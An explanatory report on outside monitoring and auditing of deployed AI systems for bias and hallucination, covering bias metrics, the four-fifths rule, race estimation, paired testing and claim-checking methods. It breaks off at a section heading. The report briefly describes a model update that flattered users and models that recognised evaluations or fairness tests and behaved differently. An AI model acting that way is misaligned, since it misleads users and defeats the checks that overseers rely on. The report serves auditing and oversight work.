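# Third-party monitoring of deployed AI systems for bias and hallucination, and whether outside auditors can be objective

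## What does it mean for an outsider to monitor an AI system in use?

In third-party monitoring, someone outside the organisations that build, sell or use an AI system repeatedly checks how it behaves on real cases. Employers use such systems to rank job applicants, and companies use them to answer customers and support decisions. This report covers monitoring for bias, meaning unequal treatment of groups of people, and hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact.

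The outsider monitors a deployed system, which consists of an AI model, its prompts (the standing instructions that accompany each request), its data sources and its software, all in use on real cases. Two firms that build on the same model can have quite different error rates.

Two invented systems will serve as examples. An employer buys a model that scores every résumé, and its recruiters interview the highest-scoring applicants. An insurer runs a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day about its policies. For each question, the chatbot's software finds passages in company documents and sends them to a language model, which writes the answer.

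Bias here means a systematic difference, by a stated metric, in how a system treats groups of people or how often it errs on them. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to the employer, and the model puts 60 of the men and 36 of the women above the cut-off for an interview. The selection rates are 30% and 18%. The women's impact ratio, which is their selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is 0.6. This shows a gap but not whether the gap is justified. Farley and Lansang (2025) report in *AI Auditing* that an internal review at Amazon in 2015 stopped the deployment of a résumé screener that discriminated against women.

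A hallucination is an output presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. If the insurer's policy excludes river flooding and the chatbot tells a customer she is covered for it, the chatbot has hallucinated. To catch this, a checker needs ground truth, which is the correct answer or real outcome to compare the output with. For the chatbot, the policy wording usually provides it. The résumé model is harder to check because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

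### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Developers commonly test a system before they release it. These tests are useful, but they run mostly in controlled conditions, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards agency NIST.

A deployed system's inputs change over time. After a storm, the insurer's customers ask about fallen trees instead of premiums. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, add that people adjust to a system's outputs. For example, applicants may learn which phrases score well and use them. These changes are usually called drift, which means a change over time in a system's inputs, its behaviour or the link between inputs and correct answers. That link changes when the insurer rewrites a policy, because the old answer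 to the same question is now wrong.

Outputs also vary between runs, even when the input is identical. Suppose the chatbot gets a certain question wrong one time in fifty, at random. A tester who asks it once has a 98% chance of seeing a good answer, and one who asks it fifty times still has about a 36% chance (0.98 to the fiftieth power) of never seeing a bad one. The insurer's customers may ask it fifty times a week, in which case they will get a bad answer about once a week on average.

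Updates can also change how a deployed system behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the pre-release evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. It had made five major updates to the model in about a year.

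An AI system can get worse even if its model does not change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's programming assistant in March and April 2026. Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once gone idle, and later added a prompt instruction to keep answers short. Each change reduced quality, but the company's internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. The changes did not affect the programming interface through which other software uses the same models, so an assessor who tested the models through that interface would have missed these problems.

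A test can also mislead when the developer or the model is prepared for it. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a warning about designing a product to pass a test, and Rao and colleagues cite cases in which AI models detected that they were being evaluated. A model could still detect monitoring in use, but observing ordinary traffic gives it fewer cues than a purpose-built test does.

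### Monitoring, audit and evaluation

Pre-release evaluation measures a system before anyone relies on it. Monitoring measures a deployed system repeatedly or continuously. An audit assesses a system against stated criteria, usually at one point in time.

An audit judges a measurement against criteria. If a chatbot made unsupported claims in 2% of sampled answers, an auditor could find that it meets the insurer's promise of no more than 3%. The definition in *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) requires an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with the aim of holding someone to account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, distinguishes two activities that an audit can involve: evaluation, which measures or analyses properties, and verification,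 which confirms whether a particular claim is true.

In practice, monitoring and auditing overlap. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts continuous review of a system's past behaviour as a form of audit, and one participant in NIST's workshops asked how monitoring differs from an audit. The distinction is still worth keeping because audit findings become outdated. If an auditor approves the chatbot in March and the insurer swaps the model in April, the approval covers a system no longer in use. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They want findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. They recommend combining periodic deep assessments with reviews after major changes or incidents, and with continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

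### Who does the assessing, and what they can see

A first-party assessor examines its own organisation's system. A second-party assessor is a party to a contract for the system, such as an employer checking a résumé model it bought. A third-party auditor is outside the organisations that build, sell or use the system, regardless of who pays for the audit.

Researchers disagree on how to apply these labels to auditors paid by the company they audit. If the chatbot's developer hires a specialist firm to audit it, that firm can be a third party under the conventional scheme set out in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which describes third parties as "ostensibly independent" bodies engaged to conduct the audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes the firm as a second party because it has a contract with the developer. Birhane and colleagues call it an internal auditor for the same reason.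 Farley and Lansang call it external and reserve "third-party" for researchers who work without the audited company's knowledge or approval. Readers told that a system "passed a third-party audit" may therefore not be able to tell who paid for it. The broad definition adopted here has the same defect, so this report defines independence separately, as freedom from financial, career or access ties that could sway an auditor's findings.

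*Pragmatic auditing* (2024) stresses that an auditor's access is separate from its affiliation. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and its internal computations. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have white-box access, outside researchers and users have black-box access, and trusted third-party auditors have a level of access somewhere in between. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and notes that information about the surrounding system, such as training data, can widen what an audit covers.

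Logs of real cases are often the most useful material for monitoring. An auditor with only a chat window can ask the insurer's chatbot a thousand questions and still not know what it told customers on a given day. The auditor can learn that from the logs without seeing the model's weights. Black-box access also hides a good deal more.

### What NIST found unsettled

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al., March 2026) is the fullest survey of the field. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from outside government. Staff also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. The survey is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how well any monitoring method works.

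Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

| Category | The question it asks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Does its infrastructure give consistent service? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? |
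| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

Neither bias nor hallucination has its own row. A hallucinating chatbot fails on functionality and arguably on human factors. Vadlamani and colleagues, who adapt the six categories to auditing, place fairness requirements under compliance and discriminatory outcomes under large-scale impacts. An insurer that diligently monitors uptime and security could therefore truthfully say it monitors its AI without ever checking an answer against a policy.

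Two obstacles matter most for the examples here. Ground truth in live use is often late, expensive or missing, and participants asked how anyone can tell when a model has gone stale. They also wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds for how far a system may deviate before someone steps in.

The publication records unanswered questions about who should monitor, who must fix what the monitor finds, and how outsiders can test continuously when third-party evaluations are, in one participant's words, "often one-off events". It also leaves open how much of the monitoring to automate. Human reviewers may not keep up with a system at scale, and participants asked how human annotation should fit with an AI judge, a model that grades or flags another model's outputs. Eight months later, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about incidents involving "super intelligence",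 still lists monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work.

### The monitoring chain

Monitoring follows a fairly simple sequence of collecting, measuring, alerting, investigating, reporting and correcting. Suppose the insurer hires an outside auditor for its chatbot and agrees to share the logs.

Each night the auditor collects the day's questions, the passages that the software retrieved, the answers, and a record of the model and prompt in use. Its staff measure the error rate by drawing 200 answers at random and comparing each with the current policy wording. In an ordinary week about 4 in 200 are wrong, or 2%, which implies about 200 wrong answers among the day's 10,000. One Tuesday the count is 14 in 200, or 7%, which is above the level at which the two sides agreed to raise an alert. This could still be a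 false alarm, an alert raised when nothing relevant is wrong, perhaps because the sample happened to include unusually many wrong answers.

The auditor investigates and finds that 11 of the 14 errors concern cancelled holidays. The insurer issued new travel terms on Monday, but the software is still retrieving the old ones, which the language model summarises faithfully. The auditor reports what failed, how often, since when and with what certainty. The insurer replaces the old documents and, if it is conscientious, writes to the customers it misinformed. The auditor then measures again, because the fix has changed the system.

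Correction is the only step that an outsider cannot carry out. Diakopoulos points out that audits in general produce information but do not guarantee that anyone acts on it.

In the Claude Code episode, the chain worked without an appointed monitor. Users noticed the decline and complained. Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the reports hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning took more than a week to find and confirm. By the time the company reversed the last of the three changes, on 20 April, some of its heaviest users had lost patience. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and customers who felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. Anthropic said user reports allowed it to identify and fix the problems.

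Complaints worked there, though slowly, because programmers can see when code is bad. They would work much less well for the two invented systems, because a policyholder may discover that the chatbot misled her only when the insurer refuses her claim, and a rejected applicant never sees anyone else's score.

### Independent or not, human or machine

Proposals for outside oversight often don't separate the question of whether the monitor is independent of the company from the question of whether it is a person or a program. All four combinations are possible for the insurer's chatbot, assuming the outside auditor has no ties that compromise its independence.

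| | People check the answers | An AI judge checks the answers |
|---|---|---|
| **The insurer checks itself** | Its staff read transcripts | Its own software grades every answer |
| **An independent auditor checks** | The auditor's staff read a sample | The auditor's software grades every answer |

The usual argument for outside monitors is that they are independent of the company. Brundage and colleagues object to companies "checking their own homework", since the people who judge whether a product is safe also face pressure to ship it. This argument applies whether the monitor is a person or an AI, and Brundage and colleagues want much of the monitoring automated. A separate worry is that an AI judge may miss the very errors made by the model it is checking, which applies just as much when an independent auditor runs the judge. Vadlamani and colleagues raise this worry when they ask who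 audits an auditor that is itself an AI model.

At a minute per answer, reading all 10,000 would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight hours each, which is a reason to use software. The auditor can have people read a sample, let software grade everything, or use software to choose what people read. None of these choices changes how independent the auditor is of the insurer. Independence alone also doesn't make the auditor's findings objective. Objective findings must depend on the evidence and the stated criteria, not on who the auditor is or who pays. An auditor with no ties to the insurer can still be biased against chatbots or grade carelessly.

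## How can an outsider measure bias in live decisions?

An outside auditor can look for bias in the employer's résumé model by studying its decisions about real applicants, or by sending it matched applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name. To study real decisions, the auditor needs the employer's records and must know which group each applicant belongs to. Sending matched applications requires only black-box access, but the applicants are invented.

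### Metrics for real decisions

Most bias metrics compare a rate in one group with the same rate in another.

| Metric | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate difference | Selected ÷ applicants in group A, minus selected ÷ applicants in group B | Decisions and group membership |
| Impact ratio | Selection rate of group B ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group | Decisions and group membership |
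| False negative gap | Suitable applicants rejected ÷ all suitable applicants, compared between groups | Decisions, group membership and who was suitable |
| False positive gap | Unsuitable applicants selected ÷ all unsuitable applicants, compared between groups | Decisions, group membership and who was suitable |

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply in one month, and the model selects 40 of the men and 32 of the women. The selection rates are 20% and 16%, so the difference is 4 percentage points and the women's impact ratio is 0.80. Reporting both numbers is useful because a small difference can accompany a low ratio. For example, rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but the ratio is 0.5.

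Measuring false negative and false positive rates requires ground truth, which the employer doesn't have for the applicants it rejected. A common substitute is expert judgement. Suppose experienced recruiters, without seeing names or scores, judge 80 of the men and 80 of the women suitable, and the model selected 32 of those men and 24 of those women. Its false negative rate is then 60% for men and 70% for women. It also selected 8 unsuitable applicants from each group, so the false positive rates are equal, at about 7%. The model rejects suitable women more often than suitable men, which the selection rates alone could not establish. But these error rates measure only agreement with the recruiters. If the recruiters undervalue kinds of experience that women more often have, the error rates will carry the same bias.

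*What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias* (Hall, 2022) recommends starting with simple metrics, because newer ones are harder to explain and lack agreed thresholds. Auditors often report several metrics together. For example, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the impact ratio, the selection-rate difference and the gap between groups in how often suitable people are selected. These metrics can conflict, so choosing among them partly means choosing which standard to apply.

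### The four-fifths rule and chance

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, set out the four-fifths rule in its 1978 hiring guidelines. Under the rule, if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, that is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disproportionately excludes the group with the lower rate.

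The women's ratio of exactly 0.80 passes. If the model had selected one woman fewer, the ratio would have been 0.775 and the employer would have failed. A result that turns on one applicant can't tell an auditor much, and the margin of error makes this plain. For two selection rates p and q in groups of n and m people, the 95% margin on the difference is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m)

Here the gap is 4 points, with a margin of error of 7.5 points, so the data are consistent with anything from an 11.5-point advantage for men to a 3.5-point advantage for women. The auditor cannot rule out chance as the cause. The gap in the earlier example, 30% against 18%, is 12 points, give or take about 8, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large.

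How many applicants would settle the matter? Auditors usually want 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap that really exists. They also usually test at the 5% level, which means accepting a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no gap. The number needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) ÷ (p − q)²

If the true rates are 20% and 16%, the auditor would need about 1,440 men and 1,440 women to detect the difference. At 200 of each a month, that would take more than seven months, and the vendor may well have updated the model by then.

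The four-fifths rule ignores sampling error. If a model selected men and women at the same true rate of 18%, monthly batches of 200 men and 200 women would still fail the rule about 30% of the time by chance. The rule also misses real gaps. With 20,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 20% for men and 17% for women pass because their ratio is 0.85, above the 0.8 threshold. Yet the 3-point gap has a margin of error of less than one point and means 600 fewer women are selected. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found more generally that the rule produces large errors of both kinds in many situations.

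The 1978 guidelines accept in principle that a difference too small to violate the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and that a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. The EEOC's 2023 guidance on hiring algorithms, *Select Issues*, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and suggests that employers ask vendors whether they relied on it or on statistical significance.

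The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on unequal outcomes are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC then announced plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines and projected final action for November, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The underlying statute has not changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still use it to challenge hiring methods with unequal effects. New York City's audit law also uses impact ratios, so auditors will probably keep calculating them.

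### Small and intersecting groups

Suppose that 20 of the 400 applicants are Black women and the model selects three of them. Their selection rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 36%, and one more selection would raise the rate by five percentage points. To detect a rate four points below a comparison group's 20%, the auditor would need data on about 660 Black women, even if it knew the comparison group's rate exactly. If one in twenty applicants is a Black woman, that requires more than 13,000 applications.

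*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows that bias is harder to confirm in small subgroups. The researchers planted a gap in the data, and their method confirmed it in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict clinical risk, the largest gaps appeared between groups defined by two characteristics at once, such as race and insurance. The smallest of those groups had 30 to 45 patients. Of the 15 single characteristics tested, 12 had too little data to confirm a gap of the size observed.

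A finding of "no significant bias against Black women" may only mean that the data included too few Black women to detect it. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such a subgroup as unresolved and publishing its size, its raw gap, a confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. When someone suspects harm to a group too small to test, it also recommends looking at other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how it reaches decisions.

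Pooling data gives an auditor a larger sample but can hide bias. The 1978 guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from the same procedure used elsewhere, when numbers are too small. But a long period may mix several versions of the model. Pooling across jobs can also mislead, because a model could reject women for engineering jobs and men for nursing jobs and still have equal overall rates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined data from pymetrics, a vendor of hiring algorithms, and found overall selection rates of 58.3% for White applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The paper nevertheless argues for analysing each position separately, and it included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

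Running separate analyses raises the chance of false alarms. An auditor who makes 36 comparisons at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms even if the model treats every group alike. Statistical corrections for multiple comparisons reduce these false alarms, but they also make real gaps harder to confirm. Repeating the tests every week also produces more false alarms over time.

### When nobody recorded group membership

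An auditor needs to know each applicant's group for all of these calculations, but often doesn't. Applicants may decline to answer, and employers may never ask. The 1978 guidelines require employers to keep records by sex, race and ethnic group, but the EEOC has proposed to drop that requirement as well, which could make the data scarcer.

In the United States, a common workaround is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from surname and address. Hall notes that large consumer finance companies have used it for years to test models without direct access to demographic data. As *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains, the method starts with census figures for how people with a given surname divide among racial groups. It then adjusts them by the share of each group's population that lives in the person's area:

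P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are White, ignoring other groups for simplicity. If her neighbourhood contains four times as large a share of the country's White population as of its Black population, the probability that she is Black falls to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 4), or 27%. An auditor who assigns everyone to the more likely group will record her as White.

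If she is Black, this is a typical mistake. *STRATA* (2025) cites research on Florida voters in which BISG was wrong for 15.1% of people and often misclassified members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. Such errors can make a real gap look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates are 20% for White applicants and 16% for Black applicants, the groups are equally large, and 15% of each are mislabelled at random. The measured rates would be 19.4% and 16.6%, a gap of 2.8 points instead of 4. Detecting the smaller gap would take about 2,950 applicants per group, roughly twice as many.

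Real errors are not random, so the bias can be harder to predict. Research that *STRATA* also cites found that these errors distorted measured gaps in small-business loan approval by up to 43%. BISG assumes that surname and location are independent within each racial group, which fails if people with particular surnames cluster in particular places. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), a study of LinkedIn members, notes that BISG reportedly works less well for younger people, which is a problem for anyone auditing entry-level hiring.

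Keeping the probabilities is usually better than converting them into labels. The applicant above would count as 0.27 of a person in the Black group and 0.73 in the White group. According to *ℓBISG* (2026), probabilities allow unbiased estimates of gaps in some settings where fixed labels would distort them, provided the probabilities are good and the statistical method is suitable. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) points out that people whose probabilities don't clearly favor one group contribute almost equally to every group's figures, which shrinks any measured difference between groups. BISG also relies on US census tables, and few other countries publish anything equivalent.

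### Paired testing

Paired testing avoids the missing-data problem because the auditor decides which group each application signals. Economists developed the method to study human employers. They sent fictitious applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively White or Black, and compared how often employers called back. In the best-known experiment, published by Bertrand and Mullainathan in 2004, applications with White names received about 50% more callbacks.

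For the résumé model, the auditor could take 1,000 résumés and submit each one twice, with a man's name and with a woman's. Suppose the decisions match in 940 pairs, the model selects only the man in 42 and only the woman in 18. The gap is (42 − 18) ÷ 1,000, or 2.4 points. Only the 60 mismatched pairs carry information about it, and McNemar's test checks whether they lean one way more than chance would explain:

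χ² = (|42 − 18| − 1)² ÷ (42 + 18) ≈ 8.8

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 unrelated men and 1,000 unrelated women, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points and the auditor would miss the gap. Pairing cuts the margin to about 1.5 points because both versions have the same qualifications. The auditor can also create as many applications as it likes from a small demographic group. It can compare the model's scores for the two versions directly, and these may differ even when neither version crosses the cut-off.

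Paired tests can show that changing the name on an application changes the decision. A gap in real selection rates cannot show this, because the men and women who apply may differ in experience. Equal rates do not rule out unequal treatment either, since a model that marks women down might still select both groups equally often if the women are better qualified on average.

A paired test only detects responses to the signal that the auditor changes. Amazon's abandoned résumé screener reportedly learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's", as *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts. If both versions mentioned a women's chess club, or neither did, a test that swapped names would have missed this. Names are also an imperfect signal, since they suggest social class as well as race. And a paired test of the model leaves out the rest of the hiring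 process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, distinguishes between the two and cites a study in which women saw fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs. Women who never saw an advertisement would not appear in the employer's applicant records either.

An auditor with enough access should therefore examine real decisions and also run paired tests. Real decisions show which groups get worse outcomes, and paired tests help establish whether the model is responding to group membership.

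### Recent experiments on language models

Researchers have run many paired tests on language models, and the results disagree even on which group benefits.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to advance applicants for about 6,000 real job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, advanced profiles with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

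*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that five models estimated higher salaries for men, on average, than for women with otherwise identical résumés. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked each model to estimate a salary as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The models included GPT-3.5 but also newer ones such as GPT-4o-mini, whose estimates as a recruiter were $899 higher for men on average.

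Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers changed. Gao and colleagues varied only the name, while in the study by Keita and colleagues the male and female versions also differed in wording. One candidate was a "technical lead" as a man and a "people manager" as a woman, which an employer could reasonably read as different experience. When Keita and colleagues separated the two influences on 300 résumés, the male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations, but the name, title and pronouns alone did so in only four. The study's main figure therefore overstates the response to gender itself, although some advantage for men remains. The two studies also measured different outcomes, and a model could advance women more often and still suggest paying them less.

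Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found little bias in either direction. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, ratings for Black names were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, and shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. The study used only 12 basic profiles in each field, so it provides weaker evidence about how the models treat other kinds of applicant than the number of requests might suggest.

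Its most useful finding for auditors is that comparing identical résumés side by side may reveal nothing about how a model treats ordinary applicants. When the researchers put identical profiles with different names side by side, the models ranked them equal every time, as they did when the profiles differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Asked afterwards about the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the researchers spread the names across profiles of varying quality, that figure fell to 2%. Position in the list had an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic signal, so an auditor who always listed the men first could mistake an order effect for gender bias.

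None of these studies tested an employer's deployed system, and hiring context can change the results a lot. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic hiring context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. A published result for the underlying model is therefore a poor guide to the employer's résumé screener. The auditor needs to send its pairs through the employer's own system, one application at a time, with the prompts, job descriptions and cut-off that real applicants face.

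## How can an outsider detect hallucinations in live answers?

An auditor can compare the chatbot's answer with what the customer's policy actually provides, or with the passages the software gave the language model. The two comparisons can give different results.

| | The passages support the answer | The passages do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is true** | Sound answer | The model guessed well or relied on what it learned in training |
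| **The answer is false** | The documents are wrong or out of date | The model misread the passages or made something up |

When the insurer's software retrieved the old travel terms, the chatbot's answers were fully supported by the documents but still false. In the opposite case, the customer gets a correct answer that the documents don't support. As far as the auditor can tell, that answer is correct only by luck, and the next one may be wrong. The remedies also differ, since replacing a document doesn't help if the model isn't using its documents.

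The main detection methods need different kinds of access and miss different errors.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check claims against the retrieved passages | Logged answers and passages | False claims copied from bad documents |
| Check claims against an independent reference | Answers and the current policy wording | Errors on matters the reference does not cover |
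| Check citations | Answers and the cited sources | Claims taken from real but outdated sources |
| Measure disagreement between repeated answers | The ability to ask the same question many times | Errors that the model repeats consistently |

### Checking claims against documents

Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that her policy pays up to £2,000 for storm damage to fences, that she pays the first £250, and that she must claim within 30 days. A checker that grades the whole answer at once can easily overlook one bad claim among good ones, so the auditor first splits the answer into three claims. A person or a language model can do this. Each claim must make sense alone and keep its conditions. For example, if the chatbot said the policy covers fences only when the house is also damaged, and the splitter drops that condition, the checker will judge a claim the chatbot never made.

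The auditor then finds the relevant passage and tests whether it entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. A natural language inference (NLI) model can do this test, labelling each pair of passage and claim as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Suppose the passage reads, "We pay up to £2,000 for storm damage to fences. You pay the first £350." It entails the first claim and contradicts the second. It is neutral on the third because it does not mention a deadline. The deadline may appear elsewhere in the policy, so after a neutral result the auditor should search further before calling the claim false.

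Some detectors return a score instead of a label. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, scores summaries from 0 to 1 against the original article and counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. A higher cut-off would catch more hallucinations but also flag more accurate summaries.

These detectors still make many mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested leading detectors on answers drawn from supplied documents and found much room for improvement. A basic AI judge did about as well as they did, although AI judges also have weaknesses. The paper also found that mistakes in the human labels made detection worse, so an auditor who calibrates a detector on carelessly graded answers will get a worse one.

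Checking claims one by one also misses omissions. Even if every claim about the fence is correct, the customer could be misled because the chatbot never mentioned that cover stops when the house has been empty for a month.

### Checking citations

If an answer cites sources, the auditor can open each one, confirm that it exists, find the relevant passage and check whether the claim follows from it. Quotations need a word-for-word comparison. The auditor needs only the answer and the sources, not access to the AI system, though a paywall can block access to a source.

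The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants on news for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) and found many citation failures. For example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope five weeks after his death and linked to a Wikipedia page about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster. Gemini put quotation marks around a description of Viktor Orbán that did not appear in the source it cited. Of 1,053 answers containing direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and concluded that all of them were bad at citing news.

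A citation can also support a claim that is out of date. Copilot told a user that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A checker that tested only whether the article supported the claim would probably have approved the answer, so auditors also need to check dates.

Law has produced the most visible cases, partly because opposing lawyers and judges can look up a precedent. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a public tracker that had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 after submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The tally can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.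 Some of the growth may come from more lawyers using AI and more judges checking.

### Measuring disagreement between answers

An auditor without a reliable document to check answers against can ask the chatbot the same question several times. A model tends to give the same answer each time if it has the relevant information, and often gives different ones if it doesn't. The wording will vary either way, so the auditor needs to measure disagreement in meaning. The best-known measure is semantic entropy, which became prominent through *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*.

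The calculation in *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, starts with K answers to the same question. An NLI model puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. "You have 30 days to claim" and "Claims must reach us within 30 days" belong together. "You have 30 days to claim, in writing" goes in a separate group, because it entails the first answer but the first does not entail it. If p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on up to M groups, the semantic entropy is

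H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_M ln p_M)

Suppose the auditor asks about the deadline ten times. Six answers are 30 days, three are 60 days and one is that there is no deadline. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 2.30 if they all differed. The auditor flags questions that score above a threshold, which it should set by testing the method on questions with known answers.

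This version needs only black-box access. The one in *OpenHalDet* (2026) also requires the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which a chat window does not show. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that estimate the same uncertainty from a model's internal computations. They take less computing power than repeated sampling, but an auditor needs white-box access to use them. Rerunning every question ten times would add 100,000 answers a day for the insurer's chatbot, and each rerun should use the same conversation and retrieved passages as the original.

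The method can also miss a wrong answer that is already in the log. Suppose the chatbot gets a question wrong one time in fifty and a customer receives the bad answer. Ten reruns will probably all be correct, in which case their entropy is zero and the auditor sees no warning. The claim-level version in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) labels each of 25 new answers as entailing, contradicting or neutral on a claim, then calculates the entropy of those labels. If all 25 contradict the claim, the entropy is again zero. The auditor should therefore also count how many new answers contradict the logged one.

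Errors that the model repeats are a more serious problem. Farquhar, the lead author of the *Nature* paper, told the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The method targets confabulations, arbitrary errors that change from run to run. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations. The true share of repeated errors is probably larger, since answers can repeat a false claim in different words. The paper proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, but an outside auditor cannot retrain someone else's chatbot.

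Consistent errors are likely to be common in a chatbot that answers from documents. With the outdated travel terms, every rerun would give the model the same old passage and probably produce the same wrong answer. Asking the chatbot how confident it is would not help much, because models often express high confidence in wrong answers, as *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) notes. To catch these errors, the auditor has to compare the answer with something outside the system, such as the current policy wording.

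### What human reviewers found

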